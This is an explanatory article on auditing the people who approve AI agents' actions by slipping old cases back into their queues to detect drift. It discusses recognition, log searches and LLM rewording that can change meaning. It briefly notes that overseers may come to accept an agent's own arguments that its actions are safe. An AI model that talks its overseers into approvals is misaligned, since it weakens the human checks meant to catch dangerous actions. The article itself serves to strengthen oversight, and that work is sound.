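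Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output automatically, override it and stop it. An amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). EU data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Article 14 does not require anyone to check whether an overseer's standards change over time.

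### The closest published retests

No blinded repeat audit of people who approve AI agents' actions seems to have been published, though a company could have run one privately. The closest studies retested people who rate or label text.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer for 51 of them (68 percent). When they had first called one answer "much better", they preferred it again 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

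This is low agreement, considering that the gap was only three days and the questions were the participants' own. If they repeated any choices from memory, their real consistency was even lower. But a move to "about the same" counts as a change, so some of the 24 changes may have been small.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a much shorter gap. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, and each saw three of the pairs again at least 12 items later, with the left and right answers swapped. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point. The next day they rated the same pairs for similarity of meaning and of form, and gave the same rating in 19 of 24 cases for meaning and 18 of 24 for form. By then they were seeing the repeated pairs for the third and fourth time, so memory may have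 helped.

The best model for an audit is *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of the growing use of the phrase "rather than" in research papers on language technology. Two of the researchers each labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, in two batches. To check for drift, the team showed each of them 40 early items from each batch again, under new identifiers and mixed in with the remaining items. Only one of the two has labeled a later set so far. That researcher gave all ten hidden repeats the same label both times, though ten are too few to show much.

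The same researcher reported that reading so many examples had made them better at noticing some uses. An overseer who reads thousands of requests from the same agent might change in the same way.

Studies of people who check agents' transcripts have mostly compared different judges with each other. In *TRACE* (2026), three raters reviewed records of agents' actions, some with faults planted by the researchers and 46 without faults. The raters confirmed every faultless record as clean, and were unanimous on 87.5 percent of the records with the subtlest kind of fault. However, they could already see the label they were confirming or rejecting, which probably made agreement easier. A repeat audit should hide both the overseer's first verdict and any suggested answer she didn't have the first time.

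### How people remember written cases

People forget the wording of a text much faster than its meaning. In a 1967 experiment by Jacqueline Sachs, people listened to short passages and then judged whether a test sentence had appeared word for word. After hearing about half a minute more of the passage, they still noticed most changes in meaning but did little better than chance when only the wording had changed.

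That interval is far shorter than the gap between presentations of a case in an audit. But if the same pattern holds over months, rewording a case would do little to disguise it, because people forget the wording anyway. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of wedding photographs to free up disk space. The overseer will probably remember the request however the agent phrases it. To disguise it, the auditor would have to replace the photographs with something else, which might change the right answer.

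Many other requests are as forgettable as a normal chest film. An overseer of a programming agent may approve hundreds of requests to run a test or install a package, and her ordinary work includes real duplicates. If such a request seems familiar, she can't tell from that whether it is part of an audit.

The auditor also learns little from these requests, because the reviewer approves nearly all of them both times. Difficult cases are much more informative about the reviewer's standard, but she is also most likely to have studied those at length and justified her decisions in writing.

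Filler cases also protect less well against vivid memories. Suppose one case in 25 is a repeat. At the hit and false-alarm rates from the nodule experiment (57 and 36 percent), only about 6 percent of the cases that seem familiar are repeats. If an overseer instead recognizes just 30 percent of repeats but mistakes only 1 percent of new cases for repeats, about 56 percent of the cases that seem familiar to her are repeats.

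### Other ways an old case can give itself away

Radiologists often never learn whether a reading was right, but an AI overseer may find out within the hour, when a colleague complains that she blocked a harmless action or when an action she approved breaks something. She may also discuss an unusual request with colleagues. Showing her the same case again then tests whether she remembers what she learned.

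A reviewer who has forgotten a case may still be able to look up her earlier verdict. Most companies log an agent's requests and the decisions about them, so she could find the case by searching for a file name. She may do this innocently, since checking how she handled a similar request is good practice. An AI assistant with access to the log might also retrieve the earlier case without her asking.

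Overseers can also use an AI assistant in place of the judgment that the audit is meant to measure. In *PriorProof* (2026), raters saw 12 pairs of mathematical proofs three times each. The three raters whom the researchers kept agreed with their own most frequent choice in 33 to 35 of the 36 showings, and so did language models given the same task. An overseer who pastes each request into an assistant could therefore appear very consistent.

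Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, suggests that unusually stable labels might be a sign that a model was involved. An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The reader divided the texts in much the same places but labeled many segments differently. Shvets argues that if labels presented as human are as stable as the divisions, they look like a model's. One reader is too few to establish this as a test, so it is better to record directly whether an overseer used an AI assistant.

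The style of a text can reveal its age too. Zamaraeva and colleagues had several models write papers from the same 200 titles and abstracts. GPT-4o, released in 2024, used "rather than" 0.08 times per thousand words, while the much newer GPT-6-sol used it 1.98 times. An overseer who reads a model's prose every day would probably notice if a request sounded like last year's version. Old software versions, dates and product names are also clues, but the auditor can replace them more easily than the style.

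Finally, an overseer often checks more than the text of the request. Before approving a deletion, she may open the folder to see what is inside. If the agent deleted the folder in January, it will be gone when the auditor repeats the case in October. The auditor has to restore the files as they were, or choose cases that the overseer decided from the request alone.

### Rewording a case with a language model

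An auditor could ask a language model to rewrite old requests in the current model's style. This might hide the requests' age, but language models often change the meaning of what they rewrite. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise student essays from 2021 and found significant changes in meaning even when they asked the models only to correct grammar.

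In one example, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. A Claude model editing the grammar reversed the claim, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also deleted "perhaps" from the student's conclusion that America was not ready for such cars. Deleting "perhaps" from an agent's request could turn a guess about what a command will do into an assurance.

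A very small change to a case can alter the right verdict. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly changed 30 short descriptions of behavior and asked people to rate how moral each version was. The table gives average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, where negative scores mean immoral.

| Change | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
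|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him" | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
| Closing an elevator before an elderly "neighbor" could get in became "mosquito" | −2.36, 1.22 | −3.47, −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying "things for themselves" became "food for their children" | 2.56, −0.32 | 3.70, 3.81 |

Schröder and colleagues chose these changes to alter the meaning, so the results don't show how often a careful paraphrase would do so. But an auditor should be wary of letting a model check whether two versions are equivalent, because GPT-4o-mini's answers hardly changed in response to differences that greatly changed people's judgments. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but the auditor would need to test that on the kind of case in the audit.

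Models can also differ on whether a paraphrase is faithful. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), two models checked Claude's paraphrases of 250 collections of tweets for lost meaning. GPT-4.1 flagged 6, and Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 20. At those rates, two to eight of 96 reworded cases would have a different meaning, which could create or hide a modest drift.

Disputed cases may be especially sensitive to wording, because a small influence is enough to change the verdict. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) surveyed people about deliberately ambiguous moral dilemmas and found that every type of added context significantly shifted their choices. Respondents answered by intuition, so an overseer who thinks longer might be less affected.

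Some changes are safer than others. Human raters in the study behind *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) generally accepted synonyms and a different order of words, but objected to even subtle changes in facts or implied intentions, and to conclusions that the original did not support. An auditor who rewords a request should therefore leave these details alone:

- the exact command, including any option that limits what it does
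- the amounts of money or data involved, and who would be affected
- who asked for the action, and what permission they gave
- every warning, reason and expression of doubt

The first item matters because many commands have a "dry run" option that shows what would happen without doing it. If a rewriter cuts those two words as clutter, a command meant to preview a deletion will carry it out.

The auditor can test whether the two versions lead to the same verdicts by showing them to judges who have seen neither, as with altered images. But with 20 judges and 96 cases, this test would require 1,920 extra judgments, while the audit itself needs only 96. It usually takes less work to keep the original wording and pick cases from a time when the agent already wrote much as it does now. If the model has changed too much for that, the auditor can mix in fresh cases from the older model so that judges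 can't recognize a repeat by its older style.

### Steps in a repeat audit

1. Store the original case along with everything the overseer saw, including the agent's earlier steps, the files she opened, any automatic warning and the rules in force. Record her verdict, her reasons, the time she took and how far into the session she was.

2. Choose cases on which other overseers disagreed, without looking at her own first verdict.

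3. Exclude cases that she discussed with colleagues, that became well known in the company, or that someone later corrected. Exclude cases where the rules have changed as well, because a different verdict may now be correct. Count the exclusions and report them, since they may make the remaining cases easier than her usual work.

4. Wait. No published experiment settles the right interval for written cases. Two months is a reasonable minimum for routine requests, and cases that she argued about in writing probably need much longer.

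5. Rebuild the case in an isolated copy of the system, with new dates and identifiers. Remove the old entry from the logs that she and her AI assistant can search, while keeping a protected copy. Make sure that approving the repeat doesn't carry out the action again.

6. Put the repeats into her ordinary work, at about the same point in a session as the first time, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

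7. Surround the repeats with new cases of similar length, style and difficulty, to serve as fillers and foils.

8. Ask near the end whether she has seen selected repeats and foils before, after she has locked in each verdict. Check the logs for searches that would have turned up an old case.

9. Compare how many verdicts changed in each direction, using a method chosen in advance. In the proof-rating study, the researchers devised their consistency test only after they had computed results with all four raters and grown suspicious of one who took about seven seconds per pair. They may well have been right to exclude that rater, but a test devised afterwards is less convincing.

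### What to tell the overseers

Overseers should know before the audit begins that some of their cases will be tests and that old cases may come back. They don't need to know which cases or when. Similarly, analysts at the Houston laboratory know that mock cases exist.

If overseers discovered that an audit had secretly repeated cases, they might distrust every later case, and their employer too. Telling them about the repeats in advance could lead them to look for them, but this may do the audit little harm. In the nodule experiment, readers who expected a memory test did no better than those who didn't, although the experiment involved only thirteen people and used images, not text.

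The overseers should also know who will see their results and how those results could affect them. If an overseer could lose her job over a bad result, she has a strong reason to search the log whenever a case looks familiar. Using the results for training and to improve the rules reduces this temptation. It is also fairer, because a single audit rarely provides enough evidence to judge one person.

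At the end, the auditor can show each overseer the cases she judged inconsistently and ask why. Her explanation may be useful, although she may invent a reason for a verdict she doesn't remember. The auditor cannot use those cases with her again. If several people are judging the same cases, the auditor should wait until everyone has finished before discussing them.

Employment law may require an employer to consult staff before monitoring them in this way, and the rules vary by country. Stored cases may contain personal information about the agent's users, so an auditor needs a legal basis to keep a complete copy for nine months.

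### A twelve-week example

Suppose an overseer reviews 200 cases a week, and 4 percent of them are repeats. She sees 8 repeats a week, or 96 over twelve weeks.

If the auditor draws the 96 repeats at random from single requests that people approve 97 percent of the time, only about 3 will be cases the reviewer originally rejected. Even if the reviewer now approves everything, the auditor will see only about 3 changes, and McNemar's test requires at least 6. Plans are a better source because, at a 39 percent rejection rate, about 37 of the 96 would be former rejections.

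Cases on which two colleagues disagree are better still, but finding them takes a lot of work. If the colleagues disagree on one old case in five, each has to judge 480 cases to find 96 disputed ones. The auditor can, however, use the same disputed cases for every overseer who originally handled them.

Suppose that, with no memory of the 96 cases, she would change 12 verdicts from rejection to approval and 3 from approval to rejection. She would agree with herself on 84 percent of the cases and approve 9 more than before, raising her approval rate by 9.4 percentage points. The table applies the earlier memory formula, assuming that the cases on which she copies her old verdict are typical of the set. The last column shows how often chance would produce a split at least this lopsided.

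| Verdicts copied | Changes to approval | Changes to rejection | Observed agreement | Observed shift | Chance of such a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 | 84% | 9.4 points | 1 in 28 |
| One third | 8 | 2 | 90% | 6.3 points | 1 in 9 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 1 | 95% | 3.1 points | 3 in 8 |

If she copies a third of her old verdicts, the auditor could easily dismiss a drift that would otherwise be statistically significant. If she copies two thirds, she appears unusually reliable, with no clear drift. Copying that much would be surprising for chest films but is conceivable for cases with distinctive stories, especially if she can search the log.

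The recognition test shows which row is plausible. In the last two weeks, the auditor could ask about all 16 repeats and 16 of the new cases. That is too few to say much about one overseer, but ten overseers would provide 160 answers of each kind. If the overseers can hardly tell repeats from new cases, the two-thirds row is very unlikely, unless they were copying from the log.

### Why memory gives false reassurance

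An overseer who copies the verdicts she remembers can hide a change in her judgment. Copying only reduces the number of changed verdicts, so it can't make a steady overseer's record show 12 changes toward approval and 3 away from it. Overcorrection could, but only if she deliberately reversed remembered verdicts mostly in one direction. A strong lean toward approval is therefore fairly good evidence that the overseer changed, provided the auditor didn't choose the cases by their first verdict or alter them in a way that could affect the verdict.

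Matching answers are less informative than changed ones, because they could come from a steady standard or from the overseer's memory of her old answers. Wrongly clearing an overseer who has drifted is more dangerous than wrongly suspecting a steady one, which leads only to a few days spent reviewing her work. An overseer who now approves almost anything would go on approving commands that could delete a database or send private data to a stranger.

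A low number of changed judgments should therefore count as reassuring only if judges rarely recognized repeated cases in the recognition test and the audit had enough repeats to detect a worrying shift.

### Whether a changed overseer has learned something

Suppose the auditor finds 12 changes to approval and 3 to rejection. The same 12 changes could have different causes. One overseer might have rejected requests to edit a settings file in January because she thought a mistake would affect customers, but now approve them because she has learned that the file controls only a test system. Another might have read every request at first, then stopped looking closely after thousands of harmless ones. A third might have begun to accept the agent's own arguments for why its actions are safe.

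The other cases an overseer has seen may also have changed how she applies a word such as "risky". Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some older papers in their second batch because earlier research had found that how common a category is in a sample can affect how readily people apply it. If dangerous requests become rare, an overseer might start to flag milder ones without noticing that her standard has changed.

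Working conditions are another possible cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that prolonged stress could shift the preferences of people who rate AI answers, and that raters with the same employer and workload could shift together. They have no data showing that this happens. They note that public datasets often lack the rater identities and work histories needed to check, and that a change in the rating rules or the model could look like a change in the raters.

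Comparing colleagues only with one another can't reveal shared drift, because they would still agree. Repeats can reveal it, since each overseer's baseline comes from before the shift. But auditing many people in the same team adds less information than it seems to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

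To check whether the overseer's judgment improved, the auditor can give the 15 cases on which she changed her verdict to experienced reviewers from outside the team, without showing them either verdict. If they would approve 10 of the 12 actions that she now approves, she has probably learned something. If they would reject 10 of them, she has probably become too lenient. The reviewers should see only the information she had, because it is easy to call an action dangerous after learning that it caused damage.

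Planting a few clearly dangerous commands in the audit can provide further evidence. An overseer who now approves more of the disputed actions but still rejects the planted commands may have become more discerning. If the overseer approves the planted commands too, they need help, whatever the reason for the change.

### Comparing different cases before and after AI

An auditor could also compare an overseer's verdicts on different cases before and after some event, which avoids the problem of the overseer remembering a case. A recent medical example is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether doctors who get used to AI become worse at working without it.

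At the end of 2021, four centers in Poland introduced AI that detects polyps during a colonoscopy. The Hospitalist reports that researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The nineteen doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations before and 145 of 648 after.

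The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

However, the patients examined before and after the doctors' exposure to AI were different people. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of having an adenoma found, so a somewhat younger second group could lower the rate even if the doctors hadn't changed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the exposure. But the patients may have differed in other ways, such as how well they had prepared for the examination.

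The overall rate could also have fallen without any individual doctor changing, if doctors who find fewer adenomas did a larger share of the later examinations. The published interval is what you get by treating all 1,443 examinations as independent, which ignores who performed them. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

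A repeat design could hold the patients constant. The researchers could have asked each doctor to mark the polyps in video from 2021 examinations, then to mark the same video again months later. But this wouldn't test how well doctors steer the camera and decide where to look during a colonoscopy. The researchers suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and focused without AI. A video test might miss this, because a doctor who knows she is being tested may concentrate harder than usual.

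An AI overseer's work is easier to test in this respect. If she decides from what is on her screen, the auditor can put an exact copy of an old case into her normal queue, where she has no particular reason to try harder.
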